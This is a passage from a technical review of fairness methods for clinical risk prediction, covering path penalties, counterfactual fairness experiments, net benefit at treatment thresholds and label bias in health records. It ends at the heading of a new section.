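Kashyap and colleagues used the records of about 5.3 million patients at a large urban academic medical centre to predict heart attack, lupus and diabetes. A foundation model, trained to predict the next item in a patient's history, summarised each record as 768 numbers, which served as the mediators. A logistic regression then predicted the disease from these numbers, the demographic details and the visit frequency. For schizophrenia, they trained a separate neural network on 1,570 features from US Medicaid data covering 25 million patients in 11 states.

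The models predict disease among people already at risk. For example, the heart attack group had ischaemic heart disease, and the schizophrenia group had a diagnosis of psychosis.

The next table gives effects in percentage points, with 95% intervals. Effects in the data are differences in diagnosis rates, and effects in the model are differences in the share of patients flagged. A positive figure means a higher rate of diagnosis or flagging for men than women, or for Black patients than white patients.

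| Disease | Effect | In the data | In the unpenalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack (sex) | Direct | 0.3 (−0.3 to 0.4) | 7.3 (3.2 to 7.7) |
| | Indirect | 0.8 (0.5 to 0.9) | 15.3 (14.3 to 15.7) |
| | Spurious | −0.1 (−0.1 to 0.0) | −0.5 (−0.8 to −0.4) |
| Lupus (sex) | Direct | −0.2 (−0.2 to −0.1) | −3.8 (−4.7 to −2.5) |
| | Indirect | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) | −1.2 (−2.1 to −0.8) |
| | Spurious | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) | −0.2 (−0.2 to −0.1) |
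| Diabetes (race) | Direct | 1.4 (0.2 to 1.6) | 3.3 (2.7 to 5.0) |
| | Indirect | 0.5 (−0.4 to 0.7) | 5.9 (5.3 to 10.7) |
| | Spurious | 0.2 (0.0 to 0.2) | 0.3 (−1.5 to 0.7) |
| Schizophrenia (race) | Direct | 1.8 (0.5 to 3.1) | 12.0 (10.4 to 13.4) |
| | Indirect | 1.7 (0.3 to 2.7) | 1.5 (0.0 to 3.9) |
| | Spurious | −1.6 (−1.7 to −1.2) | −6.9 (−7.3 to −6.1) |

In Kashyap and colleagues' tables, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, so a positive indirect effect for diabetes means that records typical of Black patients lead to more flags. When they discuss diabetes and schizophrenia, they interpret the sign the opposite way, which does not fit these totals.

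Kashyap and colleagues conclude that models trained without regard to fairness make unfairness worse, with direct effects growing by factors ranging from 2.4 for diabetes to 24 for heart attack. The factor of 24 is 7.3 divided by 0.3, but the interval around 0.3 includes zero, and the ratio is undefined if the direct effect in the data is zero.

The comparison also mixes two scales, disease rates and flag rates. Kashyap and colleagues turned each model's risks into flags, using a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms. For an uncommon disease, such a threshold can flag far more people than will ever have the disease. Suppose 1.2% of men and 0.8% of women have a heart attack, and a model flags 36% of men and 24% of women. Men are 1.5 times as likely as women both to have a heart attack and to be flagged, yet the gap grows 30-fold, from 0.4 to 12 percentage points. This effect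 could explain some of the growth in the table, but not all of it for schizophrenia, where the direct effect grew nearly sevenfold while the indirect effect hardly changed.

### Path penalties against simpler methods

Kashyap and colleagues then tried to reduce these effects. The path penalty in the table below applies Plečko and Bareinboim's method to all three effects at once. Causally fair resampling, adapted from Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), learns altered distributions of the attribute and mediators that block the unfair path, then averages predictions over them.

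The remaining methods change only the inputs. Unawareness here means leaving out both race and sex. Greedy selection keeps features that predict the disease well and differ little between the groups. "Most similar features" keeps those that differ least, however well they predict.

Each cell gives the AUROC, the direct effect and the indirect effect, with effects in percentage points. Parentheses mark effects whose 95% interval includes zero.

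| Method | Heart attack | Lupus | Diabetes | Schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.812 / 7.3 / 15.3 | 0.625 / −3.8 / −1.2 | 0.723 / 3.3 / 5.9 | 0.759 / 12.0 / (1.5) |
| Path penalty | 0.663 / −3.2 / 2.9 | 0.654 / (−0.2) / (−0.2) | 0.689 / (−1.1) / (0.9) | 0.739 / (−0.3) / 5.5 |
| Resampling | 0.808 / (0.7) / 10.7 | 0.699 / −2.2 / −0.8 | 0.743 / 2.0 / 4.1 | 0.732 / (0.8) / (−1.0) |
| Unawareness | 0.814 / 5.8 / 14.9 | 0.726 / −8.9 / (1.0) | 0.722 / 4.7 / 4.9 | 0.756 / (1.4) / 3.7 |
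| Greedy selection | 0.757 / (−0.5) / 7.4 | 0.577 / (−0.7) / (−0.8) | 0.682 / (−1.0) / 1.8 | 0.758 / (−0.4) / (4.0) |
| Most similar features | 0.695 / (−0.6) / 2.7 | 0.680 / (−0.9) / −0.8 | 0.641 / (0.0) / 1.4 | 0.698 / (0.7) / 1.5 |

The path penalty was the best option only for diabetes, where it left no measurable direct or indirect effect, with an AUROC of 0.689. The highest-scoring diabetes model, which used resampling, reached 0.743 but kept both effects. The path penalty had only a small advantage over greedy selection, which scored 0.682 and left an indirect effect of 1.8 points.

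For heart attack, the penalty reduced the AUROC from 0.812 to 0.663 and reversed the direct effect, which now made women more likely to be flagged. Keeping the most similar features left about the same indirect effect, no measurable direct effect and a higher AUROC. Resampling removed the direct effect with almost no reduction in the AUROC, but most of the indirect effect remained.

For schizophrenia, Kashyap and colleagues mainly wanted to remove the direct effect, because doctors overdiagnose the disease in Black patients. Greedy selection removed it while keeping the AUROC at 0.758. Leaving out race and sex also left no measurable direct effect, with an AUROC of 0.756. None of the methods in the table removed the spurious effect, which was still −4.2 points with the most similar features and about −6 or −7 with the others.

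The lupus results are hard to interpret. Leaving out race and sex raised the AUROC from 0.625 to 0.726, although most people with lupus are women and sex should help to predict it. The unpenalised model may have fitted the data badly. The penalised model scored 0.654 and the model with the most similar features scored 0.680, but their intervals overlap so much that it is unclear which ranks patients better.

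Kashyap and colleagues suggest that simple selection works because many items in a health record overlap. If a model loses one sign of poor health, other items can often supply the same information. They chose one setting for each method by balancing prediction error against the average effect on validation data. The table therefore does not show whether a weaker path penalty would have worked better for the heart attack model.

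Penalising one effect sometimes increased another. When Kashyap and colleagues penalised only the indirect effect for schizophrenia, the direct effect rose from 12.0 to 17.7 points, and when they penalised only the spurious effect, it rose to 19.4. Plečko and Bareinboim's targets for permitted effects are meant to prevent such shifts.

The estimates for unawareness cast doubt on the other direct effects in the table. A model that takes neither race nor sex as an input has a direct effect of zero, yet the estimates are 5.8 points for heart attack, −8.9 for lupus and 4.7 for diabetes. One likely reason is that the estimator used only the most predictive mediators, so it counted influence through the others as direct. A patient's sex may also be so easy to predict from the 768 numbers that few men have records resembling women's, which makes the comparison unreliable. Either problem could also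 affect the estimates for the other methods, so a developer should first check that the estimator returns zero for a model that cannot have a direct effect.

### Is visit frequency a confounder?

Plečko and Bareinboim's definition of a confounder excludes any variable that the attribute causes. Kashyap and colleagues write in their introduction that unequal access to care and unequal trust lead people to use care at different rates. If being Black makes it harder to see a doctor, visit frequency is a mediator rather than a confounder.

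They justify their choice by regarding visits as a sign of social conditions that are linked to race but not caused by any one patient's race. Whether that is right depends partly on what counts as an effect of race. Plečko and Bareinboim give ZIP code as an example of a confounder, whereas in the home-care graph it is a descendant of race.

The choice is harder to defend for sex. Few social conditions can influence whether someone is born male or female, but sex affects visits, for example through pregnancy and screening. Di Stefano and colleagues similarly assume that sensitive attributes usually have no confounders because they are normally fixed at birth.

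The classification can change both the estimated effect of race and the choice of penalty. In the unpenalised schizophrenia model, the direct effect of 12.0 points and the indirect effect of 1.5 give a total effect of about 13.5, and the spurious effect is −6.9. If the whole spurious effect came from visits that race had made less frequent, it would belong to the indirect path. The indirect effect would then change from 1.5 to −5.4 points, and the total effect would fall to 6.6. To remove the influence of unequal access, a developer would have to penalise the indirect effect in this case, whereas under Kashyap and colleagues' classification they would have to penalise the spurious effect.

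Treating visits as a confounder can also create an apparent direct effect. In the visits example, among patients with equal numbers of visits, those in group 1 will be more ill, and this difference may look like an effect of group membership itself. If Black patients with psychosis reach a doctor only when they are more ill, some of the direct effect for schizophrenia could arise this way, unless the rest of the record captures the difference in severity.

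Leaving visits out of the analysis would not solve the problem, because visits also affect how complete a record is. Zink, Luan and Chen (2024) compared patients' self-reported medical histories with their electronic records and found the records more reliable for people with better access to care (*Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*).

A developer can instead run the analysis twice, treating visits first as a confounder and then as a mediator, and check whether the same effect needs a penalty both times. Penalising all three effects towards zero makes this choice matter less, because reclassifying visits does not change the sum of the effects. But a sum of zero means demographic parity, which Pfohl and colleagues reject as a criterion for predicting adverse events.

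## Effects on accuracy, calibration and clinical benefit

Kashyap and colleagues measured how path penalties affected models of four diseases. The most detailed clinical results for paired penalties come from the 2019 Stanford experiment, in which Pfohl and colleagues predicted long hospital stays and deaths in hospital.

### The Stanford experiment

The 129,633 patients were adults who had a hospital stay of more than 24 hours since January 2010. Pfohl and colleagues picked one stay at random for each patient, trained on 80% of the patients, used 10% to choose between models and tested on the remaining 10%.

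The researchers ran six experiments, pairing each sensitive attribute (race, sex, and age in four bands) with each of the two outcomes. In each experiment, they trained models with the three-term loss at five penalty weights and compared them with an ordinary neural network that used the whole record, including the sensitive attributes. The table gives the results for race. "Gap" is the average paired penalty before multiplication by λ.

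| Model | Long stay: AUROC | Brier | Gap | Death: AUROC | Brier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.851 | 0.115 | – | 0.893 | 0.0206 | – |
| λ = 0 | 0.843 | 0.120 | 0.0237 | 0.859 | 0.0254 | 0.0929 |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.844 | 0.117 | 0.0106 | 0.856 | 0.0250 | 0.0189 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.844 | 0.117 | 0.0011 | 0.820 | 0.0253 | 0.0046 |
| λ = 1 | 0.845 | 0.117 | 0.0001 | 0.800 | 0.0228 | 0.0004 |
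| λ = 10 | 0.843 | 0.120 | 0.00002 | 0.800 | 0.0241 | 0.000001 |

For long stays, raising λ from 0 to 10 made the gap almost 1,000 times smaller and left the AUROC at 0.843. For deaths, the AUROC fell from 0.859 to 0.800.

Judging by their AUROCs, the five models in the table rank patients by risk of death much better than chance. But none has a better Brier score than the 0.0225 or so that would come from predicting the average risk of 2.3% for every patient. A doctor who took the models' predicted risks literally would therefore be no better off than with the hospital average.

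### Losses before the penalty acts

The paired penalty has no weight at λ = 0, so it cannot have caused the drop from 0.851 to 0.843 for long stays or from 0.893 to 0.859 for deaths. These drops account for the entire decline for long stays and a little over a third of the decline for deaths.

These models are less accurate partly because their input is the autoencoder's 128 numbers instead of the patient's record, and those numbers lose some detail and contain random noise. In both λ = 0 models for race, errors on counterfactual patients also had ten times the weight of errors on actual patients. Choosing the settings with the smallest gap may have reduced accuracy too.

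The mortality model for age with λ = 0 gave no weight to errors on counterfactual patients, but its AUROC was still only 0.869, compared with 0.893 for the ordinary network. That loss must therefore come from the 128 numbers, the network's design or the method of choosing settings.

The learning rate and the weight on counterfactual errors also vary between rows, so the table does not isolate the effect of λ. A cleaner test would hold both fixed and start from the most accurate unpenalised model that takes the same 128 numbers as input.

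Choosing the smallest gap may also have favoured models that barely distinguish between patients, since such models have small gaps. Among white patients, the AUROC for predicting death fell from 0.840 at λ = 0 to 0.768 at λ = 10. These patients all have the same recorded race, so a model could ignore race and still rank them well.

### Results for sex and age

The next table gives the AUROCs for the other two attributes.

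| Attribute and outcome | Ordinary network | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, long stay | 0.851 | 0.840 | 0.839 | 0.835 |
| Sex, death | 0.893 | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.760 |
| Age, long stay | 0.851 | 0.822 | 0.836 | 0.835 |
| Age, death | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.822 | 0.810 |

With sex as the attribute, predictions of death were much worse at the largest regularisation weight. The AUROC fell from 0.872 to 0.760. Average precision, which measures how reliably the highest-scoring patients are the ones who die, fell from 0.203 to 0.077, compared with about 0.023 for a random ranking.

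This loss brought almost no extra fairness, even by the experiment's own measure. At λ = 1 the gap was already 0.000003. For a patient with the average risk of 2.3%, that corresponds to a typical difference of less than a hundredth of a percentage point between the factual and counterfactual predictions.

The long-stay model for sex got worse in a different way. Its AUROC hardly changed between λ = 1 and λ = 10, but its Brier score rose from 0.118 to 0.134. The model still ranked patients about as well as before, so most of the extra error probably came from predicted risks that were too high or too low.

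Results for small groups are much less certain. The test data included about 520 Black patients, of whom roughly ten died. The AUROC for predicting death in this group was 0.899 with the ordinary network and 0.890 at λ = 10, a difference that one or two patients could produce. Pfohl and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

Among pairs whose outcomes matched, changing a Black patient's race to any other category at λ = 0 lowered the average predicted risk of a long stay, and changing other patients' race to Black raised it. Modest values of λ greatly reduced these differences. The model that predicted deaths behaved similarly for patients of "unknown" race, 7.2% of whom died.

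### Scoring fairness with the generator used in training

All of these gaps were measured on new patients, but with counterfactuals from the same autoencoder used in training. A gap near zero therefore means that the predictor gives nearly the same prediction for a patient and for the autoencoder's counterfactual versions of her. It does not establish that a real patient would have received the same prediction had her race been different.

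In the visits example, if a developer trains and tests the predictor X + A with the missed-visit model, every gap is zero. But if the reversed model is true, the predictions for two-thirds of patients change by 2, and the average squared gap is 2.67.

Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose sensitivity analyses and simulations as further work.

Training a second autoencoder on the same data and causal graph would be a weak check, since it could repeat the first one's errors. A stronger test would use counterfactuals based on different causal assumptions, or simulated records with known counterfactuals. Silva recommends work on partial identification, which gives the range of answers compatible with the data and the assumptions. If the missed-visit and reversed models were the only two candidates, the developer would report that the average squared gap is either 0 or 2.67.

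### Group penalties in three databases

Penalties on group differences avoid this problem because a developer can measure those differences on real patients. In a 2020 study, Pfohl and colleagues tested such penalties on three databases.

| Database | Patients | Outcomes | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford hospitals | 198,644 | Death in hospital, long stay, readmission within 30 days | Race, sex, age |
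| Optum insurance claims | 8,074,571 | Long stay, readmission within 30 days | Sex, age |
| MIMIC-III intensive care | 26,170 | Stay in intensive care over three days or over seven days, death in intensive care, death in hospital | Race, sex, age |

The researchers tested six penalties at ten values of λ for each of 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute. The penalties targeted demographic parity, equalized odds, or equal opportunity, which is equalized odds applied only to patients who have the outcome. Each of these three criteria had two penalties, one comparing the groups' average predictions and the other comparing the whole distributions of their predictions.

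With few exceptions, penalising violations of equalized odds or equal opportunity more heavily made predictions worse for every group. Calibration generally deteriorated too. Without a penalty, the Stanford readmission model's predictions were off by less than one percentage point on average in each racial group. Penalties could also make the same score correspond to different actual risks in different groups. Where this effect was large, it mostly affected a few groups.

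Penalties on demographic parity had more varied effects. Some reduced accuracy only slightly, and one raised the AUROC for the group where it had been lowest. Without a penalty, the AUROC for readmission at Stanford was 0.66 for Black patients and between 0.71 and 0.80 for the other groups. At λ = 3.6 it was 0.69 for Black patients, but this improvement is uncertain because only about 45 Black patients in the test data were readmitted.

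Penalising violations of one fairness criterion could improve or worsen another. In the Stanford data, penalising differences among patients who died moved the predictions further from demographic parity for all three attributes. In the readmission model, a similar penalty for age brought predictions closer to demographic parity but greatly reduced accuracy in every age group.

Stanford HAI's *Promoting Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Risk Prediction* (2022), a policy brief by the same researchers, states that every technical fix for unfairness in clinical models reduces accuracy. This overstates the study's results, in which some penalties had little effect on accuracy. The brief also recommends abandoning an algorithm if it does not promote health equity, which the original study also raises as an option.

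Pfohl and colleagues note that their use of penalties may exaggerate how much pursuing fairness worsens model performance. Setting a hard limit on unfairness during training might reduce accuracy less.

Rosenblatt and Witter showed that exact counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity when the background variables are independent of the sensitive attribute. In that case, exact counterfactual fairness reduces predictive performance by at least the minimum loss that demographic parity requires. Measured losses may be larger than this minimum, since training doesn't always find the best model.

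### Net benefit and the treatment threshold

A change in AUROC or Brier score does not tell a doctor how many patients will receive the wrong treatment. Net benefit counts the right and wrong decisions at a given threshold:

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t).

N is the number of patients and t is the risk at which the benefits and harms of treatment balance. US statin guidelines use thresholds of 7.5% and 20% for the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. At 7.5%, t / (1 − t) is 0.081, so the benefit of treating one patient who would have had an event offsets the harm of treating about 12 who would not.

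Suppose a strong penalty pulls every prediction three-quarters of the way towards the average risk of 10%.

| True risk | Patients | Patients who will have an event | Calibrated prediction | Prediction after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 500 | 20 | 4% | 8.5% |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 200 | 50 | 25% | 13.75% |

With a threshold of 7.5%, the calibrated model recommends statins for 500 patients, of whom 80 would have had an event. Its net benefit is 0.080 − 0.420 × 0.081 = 0.046. The penalised model recommends statins for all 1,000 patients, including 500 whose risk is only 4%, and its net benefit falls to 0.027.

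At a treatment threshold of 20%, the calibrated model selects the 200 patients at highest risk for treatment and has a net benefit of 0.0125. The penalised model selects nobody, so its net benefit is zero. The two models have the same AUROC because they rank patients identically.

If the hospital knows how the penalty has distorted the predictions, it can adjust the treatment threshold. A score of 9.4% from the penalised model corresponds to a true risk of 7.5%, so treating everyone who scores above 9.4% restores the original decisions.

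A paired penalty can shift predictions in opposite directions for different groups, as in the earlier example with λ. Suppose two equally large groups have the same background variables, but the sensitive attribute raises the risk from 4% in one to 10% in the other. The counterfactually fair prediction is 7% for everyone. If the threshold for prescribing statins is 7.5%, nobody gets one, including the patients whose risk is 10%. Separate thresholds for each group would let those patients get statins, but decisions would again depend on the attribute.

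### Statin decisions under an equalized odds penalty

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues measured these effects with insurance records in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (2022). They predicted the ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or fatal heart disease for people aged 40 to 75 with no history of cardiovascular disease or statin use. Their version of net benefit counts the events that statins would prevent and subtracts the harms of treatment. They assumed that statins reduce everyone's risk by the same proportion, 27.5%.

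As the penalty on equalized odds grew, AUROC fell modestly in every racial and ethnic group. Very light penalties (λ = 0.01 and 0.056) improved calibration by partly correcting the unpenalized model's slight overestimation of risk. But heavy penalties (λ = 1.78 and 10) bunched the predictions around the average, as in the worked example, and net benefit dropped clearly in every group.

Most of the loss in clinical benefit came from miscalibration rather than worse ranking, so adjusting the thresholds reversed most of it. But at the new thresholds, the differences in error rates between groups, which the penalty was meant to reduce, were at least as large as in the ordinary model.

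Pfohl and colleagues also trained separate models for each group, penalised differences in AUROC or prediction error, and tried methods that focus on the group with the worst results. They repeated these tests for patients with diabetes, kidney disease or rheumatoid arthritis. After they adjusted thresholds for miscalibration, no method gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training on all patients' records.

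This result assumes that the records capture heart attacks and strokes equally well in every group, that patients with equal risk gain equally from treatment, and that doctors can treat everyone above the threshold. The last assumption is reasonable for statins but not for discharge planning, where a hospital has a fixed number of case managers. When capacity is limited, some patients who would benefit go without help, and the loss may be greater in one group than another even if the model is well calibrated.

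### Clinical studies since 2024

Most recent clinical work has used methods other than a paired penalty. Wang and colleagues flipped attributes in a trained model of emergency waiting times, and Kashyap and colleagues penalised causal paths. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* argues that existing penalties are only proxies for counterfactual fairness and proposes one that enforces it directly, but tests it on synthetic and benchmark datasets. The 2019 Stanford experiment therefore still appears to be the main source of figures for a paired penalty on hospital records.

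One recent study compares a change in a fairness measure with its expected effect on patients, although it does not involve a penalty. It examines UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the probability of a urinary tract infection in young children with a fever. UTICalc recommends taking a urine sample by catheter, an uncomfortable procedure, if the probability is at least 2%. The first version used race as an input. The third, from 2022, dropped race and added the child's history of infections and how long the fever had lasted.

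*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions. The new version brought the true positive rates for Black children and other children significantly closer together and changed many individual recommendations.

| Recommendation for a catheter | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Changed from no to yes | 27 | 8 |
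| Changed from yes to no | 7 | 35 |
| Unchanged | 78 | 137 |

Anderson and colleagues then estimated the value of the resulting decisions on a scale based on the costs of tests, treatment and complications. The average value was 0.9504 with the first version and 0.9499 with the third. They conclude that fairer predictions did not produce fairer outcomes.

The second half of that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The difference in expected value between the two groups of children fell by 0.0083, from 0.0151 to 0.0068, which is more than half. Anderson and colleagues report that this change was not statistically significant (p = 0.44), but they also report a standard deviation of 0.0027 for it, which would normally indicate a clear effect. Costs may also be a poor measure of what a catheter or a missed infection means to a child. And because the new version also added two inputs, the study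 can't isolate the effect of removing race.

### A theorem about causally fair decisions

These experiments don't show whether better training could avoid the loss of performance. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, by Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, addresses this question with two theorems about decisions rather than predictions, using college admissions as the main example.

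A policy is "strongly Pareto dominated" if another policy, within the same budget, is better by every stakeholder's standards. Suppose a hospital has 100 discharge-planning places for 1,000 patients, split equally between groups 0 and 1. In each group, 100 high-need patients have a 60% chance of benefiting from a place and the other 400 patients have a 10% chance. A lottery would help about 20 patients. Giving places only to high-need patients, 60 in group 1 and 40 in group 0, would help about 60 patients. A manager who wants to help as many patients as possible would prefer the second policy, and so would one who also wants group 1 to receive more places.

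The first theorem states that causally fair policies are almost always dominated in this way. It covers counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness and two criteria based on the outcomes people would have with and without the intervention. It makes the following assumptions:

- Places are limited.
- Stakeholders agree on who would be worth helping and on the order of priority within each group. They may disagree about how much extra weight a group should get.
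- The value of helping a person varies smoothly across the population, instead of taking only a few values.
- "Almost always" has a mathematical meaning. If the distribution of patients were drawn at random from a smooth range of possibilities, the probability of drawing an exception would be zero.

The proof starts from the fact that, with such stakeholders, every undominated policy uses a threshold for each group. The fairness condition links the groups' thresholds and the budget then fixes their values, so at most one fair policy is undominated. A slight change in the distribution of patients usually makes even that policy unfair.

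Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 college applicants. For every causal definition of fairness they tested, another policy produced both more graduates and a more diverse class than the policy that satisfied the definition.

The second theorem explains why exact counterfactual fairness can require a lottery. For the patient with the highest chance of receiving a place, fairness requires the average chance across her possible counterfactual records to be equally high. No record can have a higher chance than hers, so all of those records must have the same chance. If any record could turn into any record in the other group, everyone must have the same chance, as in the example of visits missed at random.

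If the record also contains something the sensitive attribute does not affect, such as age in the admissions example, the policy may use it. The college would then have to admit students by age alone and ignore their test scores.

### Exceptions and replies

Nilforoshan and colleagues describe an exception to the second theorem. If changing race would shift everyone's test score by the same amount, a college could use race-specific thresholds that differ by that amount and be counterfactually fair. The predictor X + A in the visits example works this way. The researchers expect such uniform effects to be rare, since race probably affects different people's scores differently.

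Both theorems also concern exact fairness. A penalty with a moderate λ leaves some unfairness, so the second theorem does not imply that a penalised model gives everyone the same score. The first theorem does not quantify how much better the alternative policy is. The difference was large in the simulated admissions example, but the long-stay models in the Stanford experiment lost little accuracy. The theorems do not cover individual equalized counterfactual odds, the criterion used at Stanford.

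A defender of counterfactual fairness could partly answer the theorem by objecting to its measure of value. Kusner and colleagues accept less accurate predictions if the sensitive attribute causes part of the outcome, so they need not value a policy for predicting that part well. The objection doesn't apply when clinics miss visits at random, because group membership then has no effect on how ill patients are, and the record is only an imperfect sign of severity. Exact fairness still requires a lottery in this case, even though everyone might agree that the sickest patients should come first.

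The weaker version of counterfactual fairness in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* lets predictions depend on the patient's underlying condition, so they are not random.

*Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) evaluates the fairness of a decision-maker's goal. In one example, counterfactual fairness forces the decision-maker to ignore all the available information. The paper's own criterion permits a policy that adjusts an input for the sensitive attribute and then applies a threshold.

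Nilforoshan and colleagues likewise suggest including any concern for particular groups in the goal and then choosing the policy with the best expected results. For instance, a hospital could give extra weight to shortening the stays of patients from neighbourhoods with few home-care agencies. It would need to estimate how much discharge planning helps each kind of patient, and its staff and patients would have to agree on the weight.

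## Biased labels, unequal access and treatment in health records

The worked examples so far mostly assume that a hospital's records accurately show who was ill. Real records also depend on who reached a doctor, how the doctor treated them and what the staff wrote down. Each of these can introduce errors into a different part of a fairness penalty, and raising λ does not correct them.

### A label that measured spending

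In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that US health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs extra nursing and primary care appointments. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th. The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

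The algorithm did not take race as an input. Its label, the outcome it learned to predict, was a patient's total medical cost in the following year. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147, compared with $4,995 for white patients.

At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. In the simulation, the share of automatically put forward patients who were Black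 rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the same inputs with different labels. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
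| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million people, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that developers can fix this kind of bias by choosing better labels, without a new statistical technique for removing the influence of race.

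### How a biased label enters the penalty

Suppose a patient's yearly spending, in thousands of dollars, is U − A, where U is her need for care and A is her group (0 or 1). Patients in group 1 then receive $1,000 less care than equally needy patients in group 0. Patients are labelled "high cost" if their spending is at least 4. A patient in group 1 with a need of 4 has spending of 3, so she is labelled "low cost", but she would have been labelled "high cost" if she were in group 0.

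Under individual equalized counterfactual odds, the paired penalty does not apply to this patient because her actual and counterfactual outcomes differ, even though she is the patient the biased label harms. The other two terms in Pfohl and colleagues' loss train the model to predict a low cost for her and a high cost for her counterfactual version.

The 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness still applies to her. A predictor built only on U gives both versions of her the same score. If the groups are the same size and have the same distribution of need, regressing spending on U gives U − 0.5. This prediction is $500 too high for group 1 and $500 too low for group 0, but it ranks everyone correctly by need, which is what a care-management programme needs.

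The repair works here because group membership affects spending but not need. In the data of Obermeyer and colleagues, however, Black patients averaged 1.90 active chronic conditions and white patients 1.20. If poor living conditions caused by discrimination explain part of that difference, a predictor built only on background variables will leave out that part of Black patients' need.

When the background variables are independent of race, such a predictor satisfies demographic parity, so Black patients would make up about 12% of those above the cut-off, the same as their share of the sample. They already made up 17.7% of the patients the biased algorithm put forward. Enforcing counterfactual fairness could therefore have given Black patients fewer places than the biased algorithm did.

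### Missing diagnoses

If diabetes is absent from a patient's record, the patient may not have it, may have it without knowing, or may have been diagnosed at another hospital.

Suppose 30% of group 0 and 45% of group 1 have diabetes. Doctors diagnose 90% of the cases in group 0 but only 60% in group 1, whose members see a doctor less often. Diabetes then appears in 27% of the records in each group. Among patients without a recorded diagnosis, 4% of group 0 and 25% of group 1 have the disease.

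This item doesn't differ between the groups, so an autoencoder trained on it infers the same severity for undiagnosed patients in both. Changing a patient's group doesn't change the counterfactual record, so the paired penalty is zero, but the model still underestimates the risk of undiagnosed patients in group 1.

If the groups were equally ill, diabetes would appear in 27% of records in group 0 and 18% in group 1. The term that gives U the same distribution in every group would then help, because the autoencoder would have to model the difference as missed diagnoses. When one group really is more ill, the same term hides the difference. A hospital cannot tell from its records alone which situation it is in.

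Obermeyer and colleagues found signs of unequal access even though all their patients had insurance. Black patients were sicker than white patients but made fewer outpatient visits a year (4.31 against 4.94) and more emergency visits (0.35 against 0.19). Because the researchers counted illnesses from recorded diagnoses, their figures may understate how much sicker the Black patients were.

Test results can recover some of the missing information. At the same algorithm score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and worse control of diabetes. The Stanford model could not use such differences because its input omits test results. Even a model that includes test results has none for patients who were never tested. A hospital could fill that gap by screening a random sample of the people it serves, including those who rarely visit.

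### Missing and inconsistent race

A patient's record must contain the correct race before a developer can change it in a causal model. Studies classify the same answers differently. Pfohl and colleagues classed patients as Hispanic if their recorded ethnicity was Hispanic and used their recorded race otherwise. Obermeyer and colleagues put everyone who identified as Black in the Black group. A patient who is both Black and Hispanic would be classed as Hispanic in the first study and Black in the second.

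Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, used records with eight different answers about race and 48 about ethnicity. They merged these into five groups and removed patients who had given two or more races or "other".

Staff sometimes record a patient's race by looking at them, so the attribute becomes perceived race. In the visits example, if the groups are equally large and staff mistakenly record 10% of each group as the other, the recorded difference shrinks from one visit to 0.8. A generator trained on these records changes visit counts by too little, and in the wrong direction for misclassified patients.

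Missing values are another problem. In the Stanford cohort, race was "unknown" for 3,593 patients, and 7.2% of them died in hospital, compared with 2.3% of all patients. They made up 2.8% of the cohort but about 9% of the deaths. Pfohl and colleagues do not explain this. Some of these patients may have arrived too ill to answer questions and died before staff could record their race.

If so, severe illness caused race to be recorded as "unknown". The Stanford causal graph instead represents severity and recorded race as independent causes of the outcome, so the autoencoder must model the "unknown" label as a cause of the extra deaths.

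When a counterfactual changes a patient's race to or from "unknown", what else should change depends on why the race is missing. If a clerk skipped the question, the patient's health would be the same, and changing only the race attribute is the right test. If the patient was too ill to answer, the severity of her illness should change too, but the method holds it fixed. Of the pairs in the loss, 22% involve "unknown", before the condition on matching outcomes removes any.

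A developer can leave those pairs out of the penalty but still train the model to predict these patients' outcomes. Removing the patients entirely would be worse, because the model would learn nothing from a group with three times the average death rate.

Another option is to estimate a patient's missing race from other information. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* that a poor proxy can make bias seem larger or smaller than it is. A proxy based on language and ZIP code, for example, will misclassify Black patients who live in mainly white neighbourhoods, whose experience of health care may differ from that of other Black patients. Some methods do not use race, and instead improve predictions for the patients the model serves worst. Wang, Yin and colleagues point out that these may simply be the patients the model misclassifies, rather than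 members of a disadvantaged community.

### Studying only admitted patients

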